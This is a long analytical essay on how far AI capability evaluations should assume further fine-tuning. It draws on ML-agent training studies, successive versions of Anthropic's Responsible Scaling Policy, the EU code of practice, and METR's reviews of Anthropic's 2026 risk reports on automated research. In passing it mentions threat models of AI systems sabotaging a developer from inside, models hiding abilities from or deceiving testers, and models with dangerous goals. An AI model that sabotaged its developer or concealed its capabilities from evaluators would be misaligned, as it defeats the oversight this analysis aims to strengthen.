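
### Keeping the test out of the training data

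It is easy to train on test tasks by mistake, because Kaggle is the main source of both training and test tasks. *AceGRPO* (2026), another training experiment of this kind, took its tasks from a public collection called MLE-Dojo. It removed 68 tasks, about a third of the total, because they also appear in MLE-bench, leaving 134.

Du and colleagues also removed overlapping competitions, as did *Frontis-MA1*. Zhou and colleagues based their synthetic tasks on other parts of MLE-bench and tested on the 22 competitions they had left out. The models' original training data probably included public solutions to some of the old competitions, but that would raise scores both before and after fine-tuning. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gains in the table.

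A model could still have learned habits that suit only Kaggle competitions, such as combining several predictive models to gain a fraction of a point. Tests on other kinds of work are a better check for this. Du and colleagues had their model improve a scaffold that a small, fixed language model used to answer competition mathematics problems. On problems from years their model had not used, the small model got 43.7% right with the trained model's scaffold and 23.3% with the untrained model's. The trained model also did better on 10 of 12 tasks that involved redesigning one component of an algorithm, and the average score rose from 0.32 to 0.43.

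Both teams also used NatureBench Lite, ten tasks in which an agent tries to match or beat results from scientific papers. The *Frontis-MA1* training raised the number of results matched from five to seven. Du and colleagues' training raised it from four to seven, and their model clearly beat the published result on five tasks, up from none. But their training included tasks built from other papers in the same way, so the benchmark tested their model on new examples of a familiar kind of task.

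### Open-ended research

In all of these tests, someone other than the model chose the problem and the measure of success. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, also fixed the measure but gave the model much more freedom to choose ideas. They trained Qwen3-30B to propose improvements to the early training of a small language model, in a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, and to a reinforcement learning method for teaching mathematics to another model. A separate system turned each idea into code and ran it, and the result became the reward. Training updated only the weights of the model that proposed ideas.

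The average idea improved, but the best idea in each round did not get steadily better. On the mathematics problem, the average accuracy the ideas achieved rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds. On the speedrun problem, the model increasingly repeated two simple changes that reliably ran without errors. These changes made up 51 of 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 by the end. The model's reasoning before each idea also became much shorter.

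A laboratory can keep the best idea from a batch and discard the rest, so raising the average helps little if the best idea doesn't improve. The training also used a lot of compute. Each speedrun round used up to 1,024 processors for 25 minutes, or as much as 29,000 processor-hours over 68 rounds. Si and colleagues got better results by showing larger models their earlier results without changing their weights. With this kind of search, Claude Opus 4.5 cut the speedrun's training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, compared with 2.1 minutes for the best human solution.

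This is the best evidence that gains on engineering tasks may not carry over to research. But it comes from one model, with one prompt per problem and one standard training method, which is in the same family as the method that took Du and colleagues' model from 62.1% to 56.1%. *Frontis-MA1* used a reward that gives most weight to the best program in each group, which targets the weakness Si and colleagues found. But it applied this reward to tasks with well-defined scores, so whether the reward would produce better research ideas is unknown.

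### From small models to leading ones

The trained models in these experiments had at most 35 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. Small models improve partly by learning to produce valid submissions. Zhou and colleagues' 30B model did so in 68% of competitions before training and in all of them afterwards. Leading models rarely submit invalid work, so they would gain less from learning this. But fixing such basic failures doesn't account for all of the improvement, because Du and colleagues' model also won gold in 23% of competitions before training and 50% afterwards.

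Small models can also learn from stronger ones. Du and colleagues took their machine-learning examples from GLM-5.2, a larger model that won medals in 59% to 67% of competitions in the *Frontis-MA1* tests, depending on the scaffold. Imitation brought the smaller model to about the same level. A rival with stolen weights could also train them on a stronger model's examples if one were available, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use. For that developer, the 10.6 points that reinforcement learning added may be a better guide than the full 34.8. Even this is uncertain, because the developer's model could learn from expert staff and private research records, and Zhou and colleagues' 30B model doubled its medal rate through reinforcement learning alone.

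Model size has no clear effect in the results so far. In Zhou and colleagues' main test, the 8B model gained two competitions, the 14B model one, and the 30B model three. With so few competitions, those differences could be due to chance.

The gap may also shrink as developers make this kind of training routine, but the limited evidence doesn't show this. In the *Frontis-MA1* experiments, training added 18 points to the older Qwen model's score and 21 to the newer one's, although the newer model started higher. Both are small models from one company, and a leading developer may train much more heavily on research tasks.

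MLE-Bench Lite is a poor test of whether the gap has closed for leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol already won medals in 17 of the 22 competitions without further training, so training could add at most five more. Harder tasks, such as fixing bugs from a company's current experiments, would leave more room to detect a gain. The size of any gain would still depend heavily on how much training the developer was willing to pay for.

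## How much further training to assume: Anthropic's policies and the EU code of practice

A developer can keep training a model until the result is the next model, so an evaluation needs to limit the cost and time of the further training it assumes ($B$ and $T$ in the earlier formula). Anthropic set such a limit in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its rules for managing catastrophic risks. It later loosened the limit, then dropped it in 2026.

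### One per cent of the training cost

Anthropic (2023) set the first cut-off, as a share of the model's training cost. It promised stronger safeguards for any model that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or succeed at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. This applied whether the model could already do these things or could do them after further work costing "less than 1% of the total training cost". The further work included fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and prompts, using the best methods Anthropic knew of at the time. The policy had no threshold for AI research until October 2024.

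Anthropic wanted to avoid underestimating what "a malicious actor" could get out of a stolen model, and it noted that a thief could almost certainly train away the model's refusals for less than 1% of what the model cost to train. But a percentage is an odd measure of a thief's means, because it grows with the developer's spending. A 1% allowance is $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train and $20 million for one that cost $2 billion, although the criminals who steal the more expensive model may be no richer. A percentage suits a developer better, since a company that can afford a larger model can also afford more further training. Even so, a developer that wants an automated researcher could easily spend 3% or 5%.

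For the cut-off in time, Anthropic planned to repeat its tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute is the computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same ability without improving its methods. A company that doubles its computing power and makes its training twice as efficient has increased its effective compute fourfold. Anthropic planned to track effective compute with general measures, such as how well a model predicts text. A better scaffold would hardly change these measures, so the three-month rule was there to catch such improvements.

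Anthropic also aimed for a safety margin, with tests that would give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. Suppose the danger begins at $E^*$. A model that only just avoids the warning has at most $E^*/6$, and by the next test it may have grown fourfold:

$$4\times\frac{E^*}{6}=\frac{2}{3}E^*.$$

The model would need another factor of 1.5 to become dangerous. That margin had to cover every new method that the fourfold measure missed and any errors in the tests.

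Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) later provided a rough check on whether this was enough. It informally estimates that improvements made after a model's main training run are worth about a threefold increase in effective compute per year. At that rate they add a factor of $3^{1/4}\approx1.3$ in three months, which fits within the margin, and $3^{1/2}\approx1.7$ in six months, which does not. Progress may also come in jumps. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the tasks they helped with, so a single new one could have exceeded the margin.

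In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its policy. The review, which is still in the company's public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), said that Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

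### Realistic attackers and a six-month interval

In Version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced the 1% allowance and the sixfold margin with a requirement that its researchers show they could not get dangerous results from a model even with enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers". The researchers had to assume that someone might steal the weights, test a version of the model without the safety training that could hide its abilities, and consider what an attacker could gain from fine-tuning, scaffolds and expert prompting. At a minimum, they would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

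For AI research, that minimum adds little to a leading commercial model. Task-specific fine-tuning, which produced the large gains in the machine-learning experiments, was something to consider but not part of the minimum.

Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests. It would run a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. It counted calendar time because it had no way to measure the improvements themselves, and it chose six months because the three-month schedule had led to rushed tests. At the same time, it replaced its fixed numerical margin with an informal staff forecast of how much the results might improve before the next round, even though doubling the interval called for a larger margin.

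The AI research tests had another kind of margin. Anthropic could conclude that a model was below its threshold by showing that it failed at something much easier, a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A moderate amount of fine-tuning is unlikely to make a model that fails these tasks capable of a researcher's work. This method worked well while models were weak, but it doesn't work for current models because they can handle much longer tasks.

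Version 2.0 was also the first to include an AI research threshold. A model would reach it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically accelerating the rate at which AI systems improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split this into two thresholds, AI R&D-4 for automating the researcher's work and AI R&D-5 for the acceleration.

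These thresholds are about work at a developer, but the elicitation rule was still about attackers. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in "widely accessible" methods. A footnote defined these as methods available to a moderately resourced group without "large amounts of custom infrastructure" or confidential information. Anthropic's training pipeline is custom infrastructure, and its research code and training methods are confidential. The rule therefore didn't require Anthropic to account for the resources that let a developer get more out of a model than anyone else can.

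The rule also fits badly with the harm Anthropic expected from AI R&D-4. In a May 2025 changelog note, reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explained that these threat models "generally do not depend on model weight theft" and concern AI systems that sabotage the company from inside. So the relevant model is the one Anthropic's staff run on their own machines, with whatever training they have given it. Testing only for what a moderately resourced thief could achieve would probably underestimate that model's ability. Anthropic could test more thoroughly than its policy required, but the policy gave no reason to do so on account of what its own researchers could do.

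### Risk reports instead of testing rules

Anthropic's rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), sets no minimum amount of fine-tuning and has no "realistic attackers" rule. The company wrote that it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would determine whether a model had crossed a threshold. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with its evidence about what its models can do, its safeguards, and its reasons for continuing. The reports cover all public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risk or that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

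The new version considers more actors than the old ones did. For automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against three sources of harm: users and thieves, including those backed by leading states; malicious employees "with maximal levels of access"; and models that have acquired dangerous goals. For employees, developers should consider that internal tools have fewer restrictions and that someone might modify a model without permission. The controls should apply even to the chief executive. This comes closer to treating the developer as an actor, but it covers only employees who break the rules. The policy accounts for the company's authorised work through the threshold, which depends on how much of Anthropic's own research its models could do or speed up.

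Risk reports let Anthropic assess the models its researchers actually use, without treating those researchers as attackers. But people outside the company have no written amount of further training to check a report against. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund object that the new system still relies largely on self-reporting, but they also give a good argument for the change. Under the old policy, reaching a threshold could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause, so it had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. The same incentive applies to elicitation, because assuming less fine-tuning produces a lower score.

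The reports also lag behind the company's models. Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, a report can describe the models as they were up to 30 days before publication. If reports come six months apart, the latest one can be seven months out of date. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed, but this shortens the lag only if someone tests the model. A research team could train a model further for its own work without anyone determining that the risk had grown.

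### What doubling the rate of progress means

Version 3.0 had a single AI research threshold, a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced it with two tests, either of which is enough. Version 3.4 keeps both:

- **Replacing staff.** Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
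- **Doubling progress.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power used for training grows threefold and training methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of $3\times3=9$. Growth of this kind compounds, so two normal years bring a factor of

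$$9\times9=81.$$

Doubling the rate of progress means getting two years' growth in one, so effective compute has to grow 81-fold in a year instead of the normal 9-fold. Growing 18-fold would be only about a third more progress than in a normal year, because $\log 18/\log 9\approx1.3$. Version 2.2 used the same reasoning but put normal growth at about 35-fold a year, so doubling the rate meant roughly 1,000-fold growth.

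The example also shows how demanding the test is. Automated researchers can write better training methods but cannot quickly build more chip factories. If computing power still grows only threefold, efficiency has to improve by a factor of $81/3=27=3^3$, which is three years of normal progress in methods within a single year. Doubling every researcher's productivity would probably fall well short of this, because they would still have to wait for the same processors to run their experiments. Anthropic changed the wording in April partly because readers could have taken version 3.0 to mean a doubling of productivity.

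The rate of progress in the doubling test depends on all of Anthropic's models, the scaffolds around them, its staff and its processors, so no evaluation of a single model can measure it. If Anthropic has trained a model further for research, any resulting speed-up is already part of the observed rate, and nobody has to decide how much further training to assume. But an observed doubling, like OpenAI's sign based on speed, comes too late to serve as a warning. Forecasting a doubling could give a warning in time, but Anthropic would then have to estimate how much more its models will improve with training.

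Anthropic tightened the test in July. Progress now has to be twice as fast as the company would expect without AI's help, and also twice as fast as the fastest pace it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly. Suppose that, without AI, growth had slowed from ninefold a year to threefold, and that AI brought it back to ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate, since $3^2=9$, but the second condition would require 81-fold growth. Anthropic reasons that if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, the trend may continue unchanged.

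That is a reasonable way to define the start of runaway self-improvement. But research can also outrun oversight at a steady pace, if AI systems do more of the work each year. The staff replacement test covers this danger only once models could do everyone's job. Anthropic limits what the replacement may cost but does not specify how much training to allow for first. It is therefore unclear whether its current models would already meet the test if the company could train them to replace its researchers within two months. In its 2026 risk reports, Anthropic applied the threshold mainly by looking at internal use.

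### The EU code's rule on elicitation

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has an elicitation rule that also applies when there is no attacker. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

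According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise the risk that a test understates a model's ability or that the model deceives its testers. The elicitation must match what misuse actors could do, where such actors play a role in the risk, and the context in which the company expects people to use the model. Fine-tuning is one example of a suitable method, along with scaffolds, tools, prompts and more computing time for the model's answers.

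Internal research may involve no misuse actors, so the expected context of use determines what to test. Here, the company's own researchers use the model with internal tools and private code. If they will use a version trained further on research tasks, an evaluation of the shipped model does not match that context. On this reading, the code calls for testing the research version. OpenAI's rule would require the same test only if the company counts as its own "adversary".

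The company's expectations then set the limit on how much further training the evaluation assumes. A safety team does not have to build a dangerous research model that nobody was planning to make, but a company can avoid the more demanding test by having no definite plan. A regulator could compare the company's stated plans with its spending on research tasks and with what it did to its previous model. A company that trained its last three models further for internal use should expect to do the same with the next.

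The code's wording supports applying it to internal use, at least in part. In the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories write a safety framework that takes into account the models they are developing and using, as well as those they sell. They assess risk throughout a model's life, including during development, but they must do a full assessment only before putting a model on the market and in certain later circumstances. At other times they run "lighter-touch" tests, which need not follow the appendix that contains the elicitation rule. A signatory could therefore use a research version for months after only a light test, unless the result prompted a closer look.

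Signatories choose when to run the light tests. They can set trigger points by time, training compute or stage of development, and must justify their choice. They also define the levels of risk they consider acceptable, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that these levels include safety margins. METR (2025) lists trigger points, elicitation and margins as separate items in an example framework based on the code. But a company cannot sensibly choose them separately, because the margin it needs depends on how thoroughly it elicits the model and how long it waits before testing again.

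### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model scores 52 out of 100 on a set of held-out research tasks, and the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards at 70. Three actors could improve the model:

- A customer has no access to the weights and can improve only the prompts and scaffold.
- A thief spends $1 million on fine-tuning with public data.
- The developer spends $20 million on training the model with its private research tasks.

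Each actor $a$ can add $G_a$ points with today's methods. Methods also improve, which adds another $r_a$ points a month. After $\Delta$ months without a new test, the best score that the actor could reach is

$$S(x)+G_a+r_a\Delta,$$

where $S(x)=52$ is the score of the shipped model.

| | Customer | Thief | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with today's methods ($G_a$) | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Further gain per month ($r_a$) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
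| Best score after 3 months | 59 | 64 | 69.5 |
| Best score after 6 months | 62 | 67 | **74** |
| Best score after 12 months | 68 | **73** | **83** |
| Months until the score reaches 70 | 14 | 9 | 3.3 |

If the model is tested every six months, it passes when the threat is customers, who could raise its score to 62 at most. It also passes when the threat is the thief, so a company that considered only moderately resourced attackers would find no problem. It fails when the threat is the developer's own researchers, who could have a version that scores 74 before the next test.

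If the developer tests every three months, the model passes for all three actors, but for the developer it passes by only half a point, far less than the error in any realistic test. If the developer tests once a year, the model fails for both the developer and the thief, and only the customer stays below 70 for the whole year.

The company also needs time to act on a result. Suppose stronger safeguards take two months to put in place. The developer's version reaches 70 after 3.3 months, so the company would have to test every 1.3 months, or about every 40 days. To keep the six-month interval, it can act at a lower score instead. Over the six months between tests and the two months of preparation, the developer could add $13+1.5\times8=25$ points, so the company should start work on safeguards once the shipped model scores 45. The same calculation for customers gives 58. Since the model already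 scores 52, the company should start now if it is concerned about the developer, but can wait if it is concerned only about customers.

The same reasoning sets a time limit on the training to assume for a developer that could go on training indefinitely. The evaluation has to cover any training that could take place before the next test is done and the safeguards based on it are in place, which here means eight months. Later training can be left to the next evaluation. The evaluation should then assume whatever the company would plausibly spend on improving this model during those months. If the company decides to spend much more, that decision should trigger a new test, much as a fourfold increase in effective compute did in Anthropic's earlier policies.

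The developer's gain of 13 points is the least certain number in the example, since nobody has published a measurement of it for a leading model. If the true gain is 8, the developer's version takes almost seven months to reach 70, and a six-month interval is just short enough if the safeguards are ready. If it is 18, the company could reach the threshold with the methods it already has. Testing more often does not correct an error in this estimate if the company always tests the shipped model, which would score 52 every month while the researchers' version rose from 65 to past 70.

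## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports: judging AI research ability by internal use

A developer can also judge a model's research ability by observing how its staff use the model in their work. If staff already use the version with the most training, the developer doesn't have to build a special copy for the evaluation or guess how much further training to assume. Anthropic relied mainly on this kind of evidence in its February and August 2026 risk reports, and METR reviewed the claims about automated research in both.

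### The February case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate all of the company's AI research, and that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. Anthropic's task tests could no longer support that conclusion. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal suite, in which an agent improves machine-learning code and trains small models. Another suite uses scaled-down versions of projects Anthropic's researchers have worked on. Its designer had judged that any model scoring below 0.6 was clearly not the equal of an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

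A score above that mark means only that the test can no longer rule out that the model is as good as a researcher. Fine-tuning a copy for the saturated suite would not have helped, because a model that already gets nearly full marks could hardly score higher. In a policy update that month, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

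The conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, so this time Anthropic included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They said the model could not manage itself through ambiguous week-long tasks and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as much work in the same time. Some of their experience was with earlier versions of the model.

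The wording of the main question determines how much further development respondents had to imagine. Anthropic's report describes the question as allowing for "scaffolding and tooling improvements". In the survey, which METR saw, the question was in a table whose label allowed for "modest scaffolding, tooling, etc". Neither wording mentions further training, but some respondents may have taken "etc" to include it.

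Read literally, the question covered only the options a customer would have. But Anthropic has the weights and can do a lot of training in three months. Between July and October 2026, it finished training three internal models.

Leaving out training could have changed the staff's answers, because training might reduce some of the weaknesses they described. Du and colleagues, for example, improved a small model's results by training it on experiments that ran for up to 12 hours, and a developer could try the same with longer and vaguer projects. A model could gain knowledge of the organisation by training on internal records or by using a tool to search them. Staff also complained that the model lacked taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, which may be harder to teach. They might have answered "unlikely" even after considering these possibilities, but Anthropic did not ask them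 to do so.

### METR's objections to the survey

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and other unpublished material. METR agreed in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the risk report's evidence inadequate to establish this.

One reason was that the lowest answer option covered every probability under 50%. If all 16 respondents had thought there was a 40% chance of a drop-in replacement for a junior researcher within three months, Anthropic would have reported the same unanimous result, even though 40% is not a low chance. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

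The result was also less unanimous than it looked, because five of the 16 first gave some other answer and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. Anthropic wrote that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this person as a no. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though METR received only summaries of the exchanges. But contacting only the people with worrying answers can bias a result even without pressure, because anyone who answered "unlikely" after misreading the question was not asked to clarify.

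The sample was small, too. Suppose that Anthropic had picked 15 people at random and all of them had answered "unlikely" at the first attempt. At the usual 95% confidence level, the share of all staff who disagreed could still have been as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/15}\approx 18\%.$$

METR's doubts about people's judgement have the most bearing on fine-tuning. Its randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity made it sceptical of what people report about their own work. It was especially sceptical that they could judge the upper bounds of elicitation for a model they had not used much. Respondents to the survey had to make this kind of judgement when they estimated how good a new model could become after three months of improvements. Staff can describe what a model did for them last week, but few will know how much another round of training would add. Mentioning fine-tuning in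 the question would have made it more relevant, but the answers would still have been guesses. A small training run on some of the company's research tasks would have given respondents a measured gain on which to base their estimates.

METR also rejected the inference that risk is low if AI systems cannot fully automate research. Progress could still accelerate enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction.

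METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been publicly available for months without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field of research. A model used only inside the company has no evidence from public use. Such evidence also takes time to accumulate, and by the time METR finished its review, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

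### Model 2

In August, Anthropic's strongest model for research was unreleased. The new edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of July 15, including two unreleased ones called Model 1 and Model 2. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 1 is broadly similar to the Mythos models. Anthropic called Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and a noticeable improvement for internal work, though a smaller step than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Staff used Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

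Anthropic compared the models on CoBench, a test made up of problems that had come up inside the company and that its staff had solved. The model has to find the root cause of each problem. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, so the remaining ones are hard.

| Model | Availability | Share of problems diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | 54.8% |
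| Mythos 5 | Vetted organisations | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | Inside Anthropic only | 62.8% |
| Level at which Anthropic thinks a model could replace its research staff | | 85% |

Mythos 5 scored 34.7 points below the 85% mark. Model 2 scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5, closing more than a third of the gap. A company that tested only the models it sold would have missed this improvement, even though its researchers were already using Model 2.

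The 12.5 points may reflect differences between Model 2 and Mythos 5 in their original training as well as the effect of fine-tuning. Some evidence suggests that Model 2's advantage was specific to research. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which thezvi estimates is about a month of normal progress. He suspects that Anthropic did not give Model 2 the full range of general skills because it was meant for internal work.

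But part of the gap on CoBench may be noise. Mythos Preview scored 4.5 points higher than the newer Mythos 5, even though excluding the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably should have put it at a disadvantage. Differences of several points can therefore arise for reasons other than progress. The 85% mark is also a judgement. Diagnosing a known problem is only part of research, and a model could become very good at that while still being poor at choosing what to investigate.

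In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic explains keeping Model 2 in house by saying that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release". Thezvi suggests other possible reasons, such as specialisation for internal tasks, or concern that a release would be dangerous or would help competitors. For any of these reasons, the best model for research would be different from the best product.

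This also affects the threat from theft. A thief who broke into Anthropic's systems could take Model 2 instead of Mythos 5, and would benefit from whatever research training Anthropic had given it. A test of the commercial model would understate what such a thief could do, even before they trained the stolen weights further.

Anthropic could not use experience with Model 2 to decide whether its staff should start using it. It reviewed the model before internal use, then began with a limited deployment in places with better controls. According to thezvi, reviews at this stage are much shorter than those before a public release and rely mostly or entirely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. The company therefore still needs tests, or a forecast based on its previous models, to decide whether to begin internal use.

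### Whether progress had doubled

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which the August report treats as an early warning of much more extreme acceleration. Anthropic decided it had not reached this threshold. AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). On the capabilities index, the Opus models were on the existing trend line and the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Anthropic believed AI assistance had not caused the jump to Mythos.

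The company was also less sure of its assessment of automated research than in February. Axios quotes the company as explaining that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Observing how its staff used the models had not made up for losing those tests.

Anthropic then let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks, and METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the index scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast, and possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It was confident that faster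 growth in training compute was not the cause. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez gives METR's best guess that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

On the same day, METR published a second review of Anthropic's reasoning, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

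Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Including the internal models made that reading much harder to defend. A company that leaves its research versions out of the evaluation can therefore underestimate both its best model's ability and how fast its models are improving.

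### Why the measured speed-up does not settle the threshold

Anthropic's threshold depends on how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Suppose that the old rate was 1 and the new rate is $r$, and that AI is responsible for a share $a$ of the increase. Without AI, the rate would have been $1+(1-a)(r-1)$, so the effect of AI is

$$\frac{r}{1+(1-a)(r-1)}.$$

With METR's figures of $r=1.9$ and $a=0.8$, this comes to $1.9/1.18\approx1.6$, less than a doubling. At the top of the confidence interval ($r=2.8$), it is about 2.1. The calculation also assumes that progress would not have slowed without AI. If it would have slowed to 0.9 of its old rate, AI more than doubled it even at $r=1.9$. Since July, the policy has also required the observed rate to be twice the fastest pace from before AI contributed significantly. If the rate before October 2025 is the right baseline,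 1.9 is just below the required doubling. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the team, read the same findings and thought Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold.

Staff reports of their own productivity are even harder to convert into a rate of progress. People who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

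$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

To get an overall speed-up of 1.9 from $s=12$, $f$ has to be about 52%. If the remaining 48% is time spent waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast assistants could not raise the overall speed-up above about 2.1. But METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, so the staff probably overestimated their gains. METR had warned in the spring that people might do this. The figures came from informal polls and interviews, and METR did not treat them as a direct measurement.

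Anthropic has since published a measure that depends less on how productive people feel. The measure grades Anthropic's research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight, in 26% of the work measured, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

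| Evidence from inside Anthropic | February 2026 | Summer 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | About 2 times (median) | About 6 times, with Mythos 5 | About 12 times, with the best internal model |
| Share of measured research work that Claude leads | Under 1% | 26% | |
| Pace of progress | "Relatively steady", with low confidence | Faster, but not doubled | About 1.9 times the earlier rate on the index |

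The productivity figures come from different groups of people, so the growth from 2 to 12 is only a rough indication. The share of work that Claude leads may be a more useful early sign. It rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, while the company still thought that progress had not doubled. But it measures how much work people delegate, and a team might delegate a lot of routine work without getting to the next model any sooner. Anthropic also acknowledges the risk in using AI systems to grade work done by AI systems.

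### How late the evidence arrives

METR dates the change in Anthropic's pace to October 2025. Four months later, in the February report, Anthropic gave as its best estimate that progress had been steady for about a year. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out about six weeks before thezvi wrote about METR's findings. METR's estimate of about 2 came 13 months after the change began.

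Some of this delay is unavoidable, because a change in a trend has to grow larger than the ordinary variation between models before anyone can detect it. Suppose that the index normally rises by $b$ points a month and that individual models scatter around the trend by about $\sigma$ points. If the pace doubles, scores after $t$ months will be $bt$ points above the old trend. For this excess to reach twice the scatter,

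$$t=\frac{2\sigma}{b}.$$

Thezvi's conversion implies that $b$ is about 1.5 points. If $\sigma$ were 3 points, a moderate value chosen only for illustration, the wait would be four months. The wait would be longer in practice because a company finishes only a few models in that time, and one unusually good model can look like the start of a faster trend.

Reporting adds to the delay. Anthropic's August report described its models as of July 15, and METR's review of it came out 16 weeks after that date. By the time outsiders learned that the July models might have crossed the warning threshold, Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4, and its researchers had access to both.

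Outsiders also have trouble checking this kind of evidence. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A detailed account of how AI speeds up a company's research would also show competitors how to speed up theirs. A company can more easily publish a score on a set of research tasks, because it reveals much less.

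### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind also judges AI's effect on research partly by its own rate of progress, and its public statements in late 2026 are hard to reconcile. In October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

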